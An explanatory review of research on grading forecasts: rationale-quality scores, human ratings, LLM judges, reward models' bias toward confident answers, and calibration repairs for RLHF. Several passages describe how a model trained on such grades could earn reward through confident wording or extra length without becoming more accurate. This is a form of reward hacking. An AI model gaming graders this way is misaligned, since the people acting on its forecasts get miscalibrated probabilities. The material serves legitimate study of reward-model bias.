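|---|---|---|---|
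| Forecast and Rationale Align | The number fits the reasoning and its stated uncertainty | +0.023 | +0.046 |
| Inevitable or Impossible | The outcome is inevitable or impossible | +0.011 | +0.014 |
| Timing | The time left affects the forecast | +0.001 | +0.032 |
| Wallowing in Uncertainty | The situation is too complex to forecast accurately | 0 | +0.011 |
| Simplification Bias | A complex situation made simplistic | −0.005 | −0.036 |
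| Speculative Terms | Words such as "could" and "might" | −0.007 | −0.008 |
| Confirmation Bias | Only evidence for the favoured outcome | −0.010 | −0.017 |
| Extreme Confidence | The event "will" or "will not" happen, or is nearly certain | −0.019 | 0 |

Of the 23 patterns clearly linked to the accuracy of single forecasts, 21 were linked in the direction that Karvetski and colleagues had predicted. A pattern can be relevant even if its LASSO weight is zero, since a similar pattern may carry the same information. For example, Extreme Confidence was also linked to lower accuracy among forecasters, although its LASSO weight there was zero.

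Neither confident nor modest wording consistently went with accuracy. Extreme Confidence had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, so a grader that rewarded a confident tone would have been wrong on average. The weight on Speculative Terms shows that vague wording did not help either. But forecasters who complained that a situation was too complex to forecast were slightly more accurate over a season (a correlation of 0.12), the opposite of what Karvetski and colleagues had predicted.

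The weights for Extreme Confidence and Inevitable or Impossible are hard to reconcile because they have opposite signs but very similar descriptions. Many rationales probably score on both, so the two weights would partly cancel. GPT-4o may have marked Inevitable or Impossible when the forecaster gave a solid reason, such as a deadline too close to meet, and Extreme Confidence for any confident tone. The team had made no prediction for Inevitable or Impossible because it thought such language could reflect either justified confidence or overstatement.

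These are correlations, and the forecasters did not know that a model would later grade their writing. Someone who replaced "will" with "is likely to" would earn a better grade without becoming more accurate, and so would a language model trained to earn these grades.

### Why weak forecasts are easier to spot

Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts by grade into nine equal groups. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third. It then rose by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. Among forecasters, the largest gain was also at the bottom, but accuracy kept rising further up.

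Part of the explanation lies in the accuracy measure, on which there are many more ways to do much worse than a good crowd than to do much better. Suppose the crowd correctly gives an event a 10% chance. A forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score 0.36 worse than the crowd's, and nobody can expect to beat the crowd. Some forecasters will beat it when the event happens, but only by luck, which a grader can't detect from their reasoning.

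The text itself probably adds to the asymmetry. A reader who knows little about the subject can still notice a number that contradicts the argument, or certainty without evidence. Telling a good forecast from an excellent one requires judging whether the forecaster gave each fact the right weight, which takes nearly as much knowledge as the forecaster has.

This limits how much the grades can improve a crowd forecast. On each question, the team took the first thirty forecasts and kept only the ten or twenty with the highest grades. Their median was little more accurate than the median of all thirty, which extreme forecasts barely affect anyway. Selecting people by their average grade over a season worked better. A grade for a single forecast is more useful when there is no crowd and someone has to decide whether to discard that forecast.

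### Human readers reward length

In the tournament's last season, the organisers showed selected rationales to other forecasters, who rated their usefulness from 1 to 5 using a checklist from the tournament's training. Karvetski and colleagues graded the 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings, using EQM weights from the three earlier seasons. Readers in the later study rated how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts.

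| Correlation with accuracy | EQMs | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Later study, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Later study, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The tournament's raters did not see the stated probability, so they couldn't check whether it fitted the reasoning, which is the pattern with the largest weight in the EQM grade. This missing information may explain some of the gap between 0.23 and 0.07. The EQM weights also came from outcomes, whereas the raters followed a fixed checklist. Among forecasters, the tournament's gap could be due to chance, since it is based on only 141 people.

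Disagreement among the raters does not explain the 0.07 well. Two raters' scores correlated only 0.33 on average, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. The average of 11 ratings has a reliability of about 0.85, by the same formula that applies to Davide and colleagues' 16 graders. As a group, the raters had stable preferences that had little to do with accuracy.

Length was one of the strongest correlates of readers' ratings. The square root of a rationale's word count correlated 0.62 with its average rating and −0.03 with its accuracy. Karvetski and colleagues then used length and the 50 patterns together to predict ratings and, separately, accuracy. Length had the largest weight in the model of ratings. Extreme Confidence had almost no weight there, but it had the largest weight in the model of accuracy, where it predicted lower accuracy.

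Preferring longer rationales may have been reasonable given the question the raters were asked. A long rationale with many facts can be useful to another forecaster even if its author's own forecast is poor. The later study's results fit this explanation. Length was the strongest single correlate of its ratings, at 0.53, yet the ratings tracked the accuracy of single forecasts slightly better than EQMs did. That study also measured accuracy by rank within each question, which gives less weight to the very large errors that EQMs are best at detecting. How well human ratings track accuracy evidently depends on what the raters judge and how researchers measure accuracy, so 0.07 is not a general figure.

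### Matching human grades is a poor test

Developers often validate a grader by comparing its grades with people's. Suppose a grader correlates 0.7 with human ratings, and the human ratings correlate 0.07 with accuracy, as in the tournament. If a and b are these two correlations, the grader's own correlation with accuracy must lie in the range

ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

which here runs from −0.66 to 0.76. Good agreement with people therefore leaves almost everything open. The EQM grades correlated only 0.17 with the tournament's human ratings and still tracked accuracy better than those ratings did.

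Training a grader to match human ratings is riskier still. Using the EQM patterns and length, Karvetski and colleagues could predict the tournament ratings with a correlation of 0.74, far better than they could predict accuracy. A reward model trained on ratings like these would have every reason to learn that longer is better. (Language-model graders do often favour length, though the evidence comes mostly from other kinds of text.)

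A benchmark with resolved questions can avoid the problem by leaving the rationale out of the score. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) describes Prophet Arena, a benchmark built from live prediction markets. Every model receives the same news and market prices and returns a probability and a short rationale. Yang and colleagues use only the probabilities in the quantitative evaluation and store the rationales for later analysis.

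*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CUSP, a benchmark built from 4,760 scientific advances. Some of its questions ask a model to write a proposal for a method that could solve a scientific problem by a given date. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini with web search, scores each proposal from 0 to 10 on alignment, specificity, novelty and feasibility, then averages the scores into a grade. The proposals contain no probabilities, so their grades are only indirect evidence about how LLMs grade quantitative forecasts.

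To check the judge, three researchers graded 60 proposals, 20 each, with the same rubric. The judge's grades were 0.26 points higher on average, and the two grades for a proposal typically differed by 0.75 points. Wu and colleagues regard the agreement as practically meaningful, but the correlation was only 0.34, with a 95% interval of about 0.09 to 0.55 (calculated here from the sample size).

A small average difference and a weak correlation can easily occur together when most grades are close together. If people's grades all fell between 3 and 5 and averaged 4, a judge that gave every proposal a 4 would have an average difference of zero and never be off by more than a point, but its grades couldn't help tell good proposals from bad ones.

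CUSP's figures suggest something close to this. Wu and colleagues report that about 95% of the differences between judge and human fell between −1.65 and +2.17, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.97. If the judge's grades and the human grades are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.34 implies a standard deviation of only about 0.85 points for each on the ten-point scale. Under the same assumption, a judge that gave every proposal the average human grade would miss by about 0.68 points on average, slightly less than the real judge's 0.75.

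The judge's grades can also rise without a matching improvement in foresight. The average grade rose from 3.26 for GPT-4o to 5.04 for the newer GPT-5.4. Higher marks for specificity and novelty account for about 80% of that increase. Alignment, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a match with the method that later succeeded, accounts for about 15%. On CUSP's yes/no questions about whether an advance would happen, GPT-4o was right 52% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%, while guessing would give 50%.

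## Do reward models prefer confident forecasts to calibrated ones?

Most of the reward models that researchers have tested give higher scores to answers that sound sure, even when the answers are wrong. Although reward models learn from human preferences, the tournament's human raters gave almost no weight to extreme confidence. The tests of reward models are only indirect evidence about forecasts, because they used ordinary prompts and questions with known answers.

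### A confidence score can outweigh the answer

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, started with RewardBench, a collection of about 3,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They added an instruction to rate confidence in the answer from 0 to 10, then attached a random score, such as "Confidence: 2", to each answer. High scores ranged from 7 to 10 and low scores from 0 to 3.

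The table shows results for two models. ArmoRM is an ordinary reward model. Tulu 2 DPO is a language model trained directly on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and its word probabilities can serve as a reward. The percentages exclude ties.

| Comparison | ArmoRM | Tulu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Prefers the better answer when neither has a score | 92% | 75% |
| Prefers a high score to a low one on the same better answer | 97% | 60% |
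| Prefers a high score to a low one on the same worse answer | 87% | 59% |
| Prefers the better answer with a low score to the worse answer with a high score | 41% | 64% |

ArmoRM preferred high confidence scores on 87% of the worse answers as well as on the better ones, which is evidence of bias because only good answers deserve confidence. Some of the worse answers may have been correct but less helpful, so high confidence was not always a mistake. But that can't explain why ArmoRM chose the better answer only 41% of the time when the worse one had the higher confidence score.

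Leng and colleagues tested 15 models in this way, and all of them preferred high confidence scores on both the better and the worse answers. The effect was usually weaker without the instruction to state a confidence score. Without it, ArmoRM preferred the high score on only 53% of the worse answers, and StableLM 2 preferred low scores. Forecasting questions ask for a probability, so the results with the instruction are probably more relevant.

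When a grader can't tell whether an answer is right, rewarding confidence can make its grades more accurate. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put four-option exam questions to nine language models, and 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of those that expressed doubt. But, as with the EQM grades, rewarding confidence stops working when developers train a model on the grades.

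### Two repairs to the training reward

Leng and colleagues propose two changes to reinforcement learning with PPO, the method behind DeepForecaster-PPO. Neither requires anyone to check which answers are correct.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. Each prompt in the new training data has four versions of an answer: the better answer with a high and a low confidence score, and the worse answer with a high and a low score. Training minimises

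Loss = −ln σ(R(better, high) − R(better, low)) − ln σ(R(worse, low) − R(worse, high))

R is the reward, and σ is the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in rewards into a probability. The loss falls when better answers get a higher reward with a high score than with a low one, and worse answers get the reverse. In a reward model built on Llama 3, training with this loss reduced how often the model preferred high scores on worse answers from 94% to 38%. It also reduced how often the model preferred them on better answers, where it ideally would, from 97% to 64%.

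The second repair, PPO-C, leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its output. Software removes the confidence score from the answer, obtains a reward r̂ for the answer alone, and compares it with a running average a of recent rewards. With the confidence score s rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − a)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the running average is 1. An answer that earns 2 on its own gets 2.8 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, and 1.2 if it states 0.1. An answer that earns 0 gets −0.8 if the stated confidence is 0.9, and 0.8 if it is 0.1.

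Leng and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with each method and tested them on six sets of questions, with and without step-by-step reasoning. They measured calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better. They also reported the AUC, the chance that a correct answer has a higher confidence score than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means the confidence scores don't help tell right answers from wrong ones. The figures below are simple averages over the 24 tests, calculated here from the published results.

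| Training | ECE | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.38 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.36 | 0.56 | 59% |
| PPO with some prompts asking for confidence | 0.39 | 0.53 | 59% |
| PPO-M | 0.31 | 0.56 | 60% |
| PPO-C | 0.30 | 0.56 | 60% |

Ordinary PPO lowered the ECE in 13 of the 24 tests, although Leng and colleagues describe it as harmful to calibration. Higher accuracy may be one reason. A model that always states full confidence has an ECE equal to its error rate, so its ECE falls when it answers more questions correctly, even though its stated confidence hasn't changed. The clearest sign of harm comes from PPO with prompts that asked for confidence, which gave the unrepaired reward model confidence scores to reward. In that version, Llama's AUC on science exam questions without step-by-step reasoning was 0.50, compared with 0.65 under ordinary PPO.

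Both repairs gave a lower ECE than ordinary PPO, PPO-C in all 24 tests and PPO-M in 23. But the AUC hardly changed, which suggests that the models mostly learned to state lower confidence in all their answers and got little better at recognising which ones were wrong. On one common-sense test, PPO-C brought Llama's ECE down to 0.05, with an accuracy of 77% and an AUC of 0.58. A model that gave 77% confidence every time would have a perfect ECE there and an AUC of 0.5, much like the uninformed forecaster who gives 50% for every question.

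A version of PPO-M's loss for DPO did better, reducing the average ECE from 0.39 to 0.26. It also raised the average AUC from 0.56 to 0.62, so the confidence scores became somewhat more informative.

Both repairs have a further weakness for forecasts: neither rewards a moderate probability when it is the right one. PPO-C's reward is linear in the stated confidence, s. If an answer is expected to score slightly above average, the expected reward is highest at s = 1, and if slightly below, at s = 0. Like absolute error, this rule rewards exaggeration, and longer training could push stated confidence towards the extremes. PPO-M's loss compares only high confidence scores with low ones, so it can teach a reward model to prefer 8 to 2 for a good answer, but not 6 to 8 when the right number is 6.

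### Newer reward models penalise doubt

The reward models in these experiments are now old, and developers have since tried to train several known biases out of newer ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on multiple-choice questions about maths, general knowledge and reasoning. One of the models led the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They worded each answer both directly ("The answer is X") and with a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X").

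They argue that an unbiased reward model that is capable of the task should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

r(correct, direct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, direct)

When an answer was wrong, the models mostly preferred the confident version, though the hedged one should have scored higher. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, preferred the hedged version only 5% of the time on average. The one exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one question set.

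Fein and colleagues also found that hedging a correct answer reduced how often reward models scored it above a direct wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above the direct wrong one only 26.5% of the time. Training a model on these rewards would favour stating a wrong answer directly over hedging a correct one.

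### Removing doubt from the hidden state

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the bias without retraining the reward model. Before a reward model produces its score, it represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. They looked for a direction in the space of hidden states that separates hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it.

To find the direction, the team recorded the hidden states for hedged and direct versions of the same answers and took the difference between the two averages:

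d = (mean hedged state − mean direct state), scaled to length 1

For any new answer with hidden state h, they subtract the part that lies along d:

h′ = h − α(d · h)d

The product d · h measures the hidden state's component along d, and α sets how much of that component to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it. The reward model then computes its score from h′ as usual.

To illustrate the effect with invented numbers, suppose each answer's state has two numbers, one for directness and one for correctness, and the reward is their sum. A direct wrong answer with state (3, 0) gets a reward of 3, while a hedged correct answer with state (0, 2) gets 2. Hedging changes only the first number, so the projection sets that number to zero. The rewards become 0 and 2, and the correct answer now scores higher.

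The table gives results before and after the repair, averaged over the four question sets. Under the required ordering, the last two columns would both be 100%.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Prefers hedged wrong answer to direct wrong one | Prefers direct correct answer to hedged correct one* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 5% → 60% | 98% → 65% |
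| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 13% → 64% | 97% → 68% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 5% → 60% | 99% → 63% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 26% → 70% | 95% → 72% |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 34% → 46% | 70% → 59% |

*On questions where the model ranks the direct answers correctly.

The repair nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty, but it also weakened the justified preference for a direct correct answer. The models became much less sensitive to hedging without learning when it is appropriate. Some useful sensitivity remained. On questions that Skywork-Llama-8B ranked correctly, the repaired model preferred the direct version of the correct answer 65% of the time, compared with 39% on questions it got wrong.

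The repair for hedging left average accuracy on RewardBench2, which covers a much wider range of tasks, unchanged at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 rate how much uncertainty the answers expressed in 257 cases where the repair changed a model's preferred answer. The newly preferred answers scored 3.29 on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40 for those preferred before. This confirms that the direction is related to doubt in other kinds of text, but it doesn't show that the extra doubt was justified.

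In a separate test, closer to a stated probability, Fein and colleagues attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer. They recorded which label earned the highest reward and correlated it with whether the reward model had identified the correct answer to that question. They then removed the directions associated with the three labels, at various strengths. A higher correlation below means that the preferred label is a better guide to whether the reward model was correct.

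| Reward model | No repair | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Fully removing the confidence directions doubled the correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by more than half for the other two models. In those two, the directions evidently also carried useful information about correctness. Anyone applying the repair must therefore choose α separately for each reward model, which requires questions with known answers, and no such questions exist for forecasts about AI in 2040.

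The repair also requires access to the hidden state, so it can't be used on models available only through a company's interface. It works only on biases that lie mostly along one or a few directions. It failed for sycophancy, the tendency to favour answers that agree with the user, because removing the sycophancy direction also reduced agreement with users who were right.

### What a bonus for confidence would do to a forecast

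Neither Leng and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues tested forecasts of future events. This matters because the ideal confidence in a known answer is 100%, while the ideal forecast for an event with a true chance of 60% is 60%.

Fein and colleagues require the same ordering that the Brier score gives after a question resolves. Forecasts of 90% and 60% for the right outcome score 0.01 and 0.16, while forecasts of 60% and 90% for the wrong outcome score 0.36 and 0.81. Before resolution, the outcome is unknown, so a reward model could satisfy the ordering on every exam question and still have no sound way to choose between 60% and 90% for an open one.

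The bias might also be weaker for forecasts, because the probability in a forecast is the answer itself. A low rating such as "Confidence: 2" is a comment on a separate answer, and may suggest that the answer is poor.

A simple model shows what would happen if the bias did carry over. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q, above 0.5, and states p. The reward is minus the Brier score, plus a bonus of L times the stated probability:

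Reward = −(p − o)² + Lp

Substituting the earlier formula for the expected Brier score gives

Expected reward = −(p − q)² − q(1 − q) + Lp

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives −2(p − q) + L = 0, and therefore

p = q + L/2, up to a maximum of 1

A forecaster who believes 60% does best by stating 70% if L is 0.2, and 100% if L is 0.8. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.24 to 0.25 in the first case and to 0.40 in the second. The reward used here is illustrative, not measured. The experiments show which of two answers a reward model scores higher, but not how much lost accuracy a gain in confidence can offset, so they can't be used to estimate L.

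Even the small bonus, with L at 0.2, turns every belief of 90% or more into a forecast of 100%, so a reader can no longer distinguish a 10% chance of being wrong from a 1% chance. If the bonus rewards confidence in either direction, beliefs below 50% shift down by 10 percentage points, and a forecaster who believes there is an 8% chance of a catastrophe would score best by stating 0%. Forecasts between 40% and 60% would disappear, because a belief of 51% becomes 61% and a belief of 49% becomes 39%.

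Replacing the Brier score with the log score would prevent false certainty but not exaggeration. A forecaster who believes 60% would state about 65% with L at 0.2 and 75% with L at 0.8. No finite bonus would make her state 100%, because the log score's penalty for being wrong at 100% is infinite.

### Do people prefer definite probabilities?

One proposed cause of the bias is that people prefer definite statements and reward models learn this from their choices. Zhou and colleagues examined data sets of human and other preferences used to train the open DeBERTa reward model that Fein and colleagues later tested. They found a bias against expressions of uncertainty, which appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, but no preference for expressions of certainty. Phrases such as "I'm 100% certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%.

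The reward model showed the same ordering more strongly. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, openings that stressed certainty scored 0.82, and hedged openings scored −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the plain and hedged averages corresponds to choosing the plain opening more than 99% of the time. In the preference data, raters chose hedged texts only 9% less often than plain ones. That small difference doesn't readily explain the reward model's large gap, though the gap may be partly an artefact of scoring unusual replies that stop before giving the answer.

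Readers, however, tend to treat a plain statement as a certain one. In an experiment with 25 people, Zhou and colleagues found that participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on answers that stressed certainty. When an answer was hedged, they looked it up themselves about 90% of the time. A preference for plain text is therefore partly a preference for text that readers take as certain. A quantitative forecast can't be plain, because it has to state how likely the event is, and any probability between 0% and 100% conveys some doubt.

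People's ratings of numerical forecasts are also a poor guide because they can depend on which outcome the forecast names. Yeung (2014), in *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions*, asked people who knew the outcome to rate the accuracy of forecasts. In one experiment, some of the 112 participants read that University B had a 30% chance of winning a football game, and others read that University A had a 70% chance. University B won. The two forecasts are logically equivalent and have the same Brier score, 0.49. But across seven experiments, Yeung found that people judged a forecast to be more accurate if it named the outcome that occurred, sometimes even when its probability was worse.

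Yeung suggests that people may remember only the gist of a forecast, such as "some chance that B will win", and give less weight to the number than to the outcome the forecast names. Raters who do this can't teach a reward model to prefer 60% to 90% when 60% is right, but they have no particular reason to teach it to prefer 90%. The experiments compared equivalent forecasts whose outcomes people knew, so they don't show whether people prefer definite probabilities for future events.

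Reward models could also come to prefer high confidence scores even if raters don't favor confidence. According to Leng and colleagues, the data used to train reward models rarely contain explicit confidence scores, so a reward model has to extrapolate from other text when a response includes "Confidence: 2". It may treat the number as a low grade that the writer has given the answer.

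## Does the size of a number or the gravity of an event distort how its probability is judged?

Besides how sure a forecast sounds, three other things might distort its grade: the size of the stated probability, the size of the forecast quantity, and the gravity or desirability of the event. A forecast of AI risk can involve all three. For example, "There is a 0.1% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause $100 billion of damage this year" combines a tiny probability with a huge quantity and a grave event.

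No published study appears to have tested graders for any of these effects. The closest evidence is the correlation between stated probabilities and peer grades among Davide and colleagues' 16 models, which can't separate the effect of the number from that of the explanation. The rest of the evidence comes from people and from language models that state probabilities or intervals themselves, so it bears only indirectly on grading.

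### People overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones

To most people, a 10% chance feels like more than 10% and a 90% chance feels like less than 90%. A graph of perceived against true probability is shaped like an inverse S, steep near 0% and 100% and flatter in the middle. *The Bayesian Origin of the Probability Weighting Function* (Tong, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes this pattern as one of the most robust findings in research on decisions. It appears when people price lotteries, choose between gambles, or estimate what share of the dots in a picture are black.

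The distortion is easiest to describe in log odds:

λ(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A probability of 50% has log odds of 0, 90% has 2.2 and 99% has 4.6. Probabilities below 50% have the same values with a minus sign, so 1% has −4.6. This scale stretches both ends, and the step from 0.1% to 1% is as long as the step from 50% to 91%. A common model of human judgement says that perceived log odds are a straight-line function of true log odds:

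λ(perceived) = γ × λ(true) + c

A slope γ between 0 and 1 produces the inverse S. The table uses an invented slope of 0.6 and sets c to 0, which makes the curve cross at 50%.

| True probability | Perceived probability | Difference (points) | Perceived ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | +1.5 | 16 |
| 1% | 6% | +5 | 6 |
| 10% | 21% | +11 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1 |
| 90% | 79% | −11 | 0.9 |
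| 99% | 94% | −5 | 0.95 |

In percentage points, the distortion is largest around 10% and 90%. As a ratio, it is largest for the rarest events.

Researchers disagree about the cause. Some think the brain stores probabilities as noisy log odds. Others point out that near the end of a bounded scale, errors can only go inwards. A third group argues that the brain is most precise about the probabilities it encounters most often. Tong and colleagues treat these explanations as special cases of one model, in which the brain receives a noisy signal of the probability and combines it with prior expectations to make a best guess. They fitted several versions of the model to data from 86 people who had estimated proportions of dots. The version that assumed least about the brain's precision fitted best, and it put the greatest precision near 0% and 100%. In a new experiment, the proportions clustered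 around two values, and participants' expectations shifted to match.

The best guess in this model minimizes average squared error, so some distortion is a sensible response to noise. Squared error also gives little weight to mistakes about rare events, which matters for grading.

### Do model forecasters avoid extreme probabilities?

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater, similarly reports that language models hedge towards 50%. A model might give 60% when the true chance is 85%, or 95% when the outcome is already certain, on the grounds that something unexpected could happen. Alur and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences causes this.

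They correct the forecasts with Platt scaling, which is also a straight line in log odds:

λ(corrected) = a × λ(stated) + b

A slope (a) above 1 pushes forecasts away from the middle. If a forecaster had the distortion in the table, a slope of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, would undo it exactly. Moving 60% to 85% with b at 0 takes a slope of about 4.3. That slope would also turn 90% into 99.99%, so the example is probably not typical.

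Forecasts show a bias when events given 60% happen much more than 60% of the time. A single forecast of 60% for an event with a true chance of 85% isn't always biased, because a forecaster that has missed some of the evidence should be closer to 50%.

*Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* (Schwarz, 2026), a blog post from the forecasting company FutureSearch, gives four examples from an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. In one, the agent estimated turnout in New York's 2025 mayoral election at 1.34 million by multiplying the 1.1 million votes in the primary by a historical ratio of 1.22. It then gave only a 25% chance that turnout would exceed 1.3 million, and more than 2 million people voted. Schwarz thinks the agent backed away from its conclusion because it seemed too extreme.

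These examples are weak evidence that models avoid extreme probabilities. They come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, which was bound to include some large errors. In the turnout example, an estimate of 1.34 million puts the chance of passing 1.3 million only slightly above 50%, and the agent's 25% is further from 50% than that. In the other three cases, the agent gave 8% and 10% to events that happened and 85% to one that didn't, so a forecast closer to 50% would have scored better each time. The turnout example does show a probability that contradicts its rationale, which a grader could notice without knowing the outcome. In Karvetski and colleagues' data, agreement between number and reasoning was the best single sign of accuracy.

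A grader that relies on its own estimate favours forecasts close to that estimate, so if such graders hedge as Alur and colleagues describe, they will mark down forecasts that are rightly extreme. Reward models' bias towards confident-sounding answers would have the opposite effect, but both biases could occur in the same grader, which could prefer answers that sound sure while hedging its own estimates.

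### How models read words such as "unlikely"

Many rationales express probabilities in words, so a grader has to decide whether "unlikely" fits a stated 15%. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100, ten times each. They compared the averages with a synthesis of 20 human studies.

The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do and gave almost exactly the same numbers as people for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave the other words higher numbers than people do. The largest gap was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 and people put at 37 on average. Some people read "possible" as close to zero and others as close to 50, so few people's readings are close to the human average.

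It is less clear whether models inflate negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. The extra inflation averaged 2.1 points across the models, with a median of 0.9, and was borderline statistically significant. When the models also had to explain their answers, the difference was not significant. Petridis and colleagues call the result suggestive.

Models also treat opposite words more symmetrically than people do. People's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85, while the models' add up to about 96. A grader that reads words this way would sometimes find a mismatch between word and number that a human reader would not, but the mismatch would usually be only a few points.

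For small risks, the bigger problem is that the vocabulary is too coarse. The 11 expressions include nothing between "impossible" and "very unlikely", so a forecaster limited to them would have to use the same words for 0.1% and 1%.

### Why a ten-point grade can hardly register a tenfold error

Suppose the true risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% and a forecaster states 1%. The expected Brier score worsens by the square of the error:

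(0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.000081

For the log score, the expected cost of stating p when the true chance is q is

q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

which here comes to about 0.0067 nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. The table compares this with two other errors.

| True chance | Stated probability | Cost in Brier score | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
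| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.0141 |
| 50% | 60% | 0.01 | 0.0204 |

The penalty for forecasting 60% on a coin toss is over 120 times the penalty for overstating a small risk tenfold under the Brier score, but only three times under the log score. The log score also penalises a tenfold understatement about twice as heavily as a tenfold overstatement, while the Brier score penalises both equally.

A grader that converted expected scores into marks out of ten would have to choose the range of scores that the marks cover. The next table shows how far apart the grades for 0.1% and 1% would be if the true risk were 0.1%. The last column gives the number of runs per forecast needed for the difference to reach twice its standard error, assuming that grades have a standard deviation of one point across runs.

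| Ten points correspond to | Difference in grade | Runs needed per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Brier scores from 0 to 1 | 0.0008 | 12 million |
| Brier scores from 0 to 0.25 | 0.003 | 760,000 |
| Log scores from 0 to 0.69 | 0.1 | 850 |

The upper limits in the second and third rows are the scores for always saying 50%. If the judge gives the same whole-number grade on every run, even millions of runs won't reveal a difference. Any bias would be much larger than the difference. For example, a half-point bonus for confident wording would be about 600 times the gap in the first row.

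The error matters much more to anyone who has to act on the forecast. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion at 0.1% and $10 billion at 1%. Some industries regulate far smaller risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. If the true chance is one in a billion, a forecast of one in a million worsens the expected Brier score by about a trillionth.

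A rubric could ask whether the forecast has the right order of magnitude, and deduct several marks if it doesn't. The grader would need its own estimate of the risk. With the distortion in the first table, a grader would judge a true risk of 0.1% to be 1.6%, so the tenfold overstatement would look about right and the correct forecast would look far too low.

### Large quantities and narrow intervals

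Quantities raise different problems because most have no upper limit. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) gave 11 models 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as how large the world's silver shortage would be in 2025. The questions resolved between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search a fixed collection of earlier articles, and gave intervals meant to contain the outcome 90% of the time.

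No model's intervals contained the outcome 90% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage, at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 the lowest, at 61.5%. Coverage was lower for large numbers. Most models' intervals contained outcomes between 1 and 10 more than 80% of the time, but for outcomes above 100,000, most models had coverage below 65% and several were below 50%.

Under the ordinary interval score, questions with large numbers would dominate the average, so Qin and Andriushchenko apply it to logarithms. For an interval from l to u, the log interval score is

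Log interval = ln(u/l) + (2/α) × ln(factor by which x falls outside the interval)

The second term is zero if the outcome x falls inside the interval. For a 90% interval, α is 0.1 and 2/α is 20. If a model's interval is 100,000 to 200,000 and the outcome is 250,000, the width adds 0.69 and the miss adds 20 × ln(1.25) = 4.46, for a total of 5.2. An interval of 100 to 200 with an outcome of 250 gets the same score.

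Even on this scale, the models did worse with very large numbers. Most had average scores above 10, and Gemini 3 Pro's was 23.7. It could have usually missed by a factor of about three, or sometimes got the unit wrong. Confusing thousands with millions adds about 138 to the score for a question, so one such mistake in every six questions would alone produce an average of about 23.

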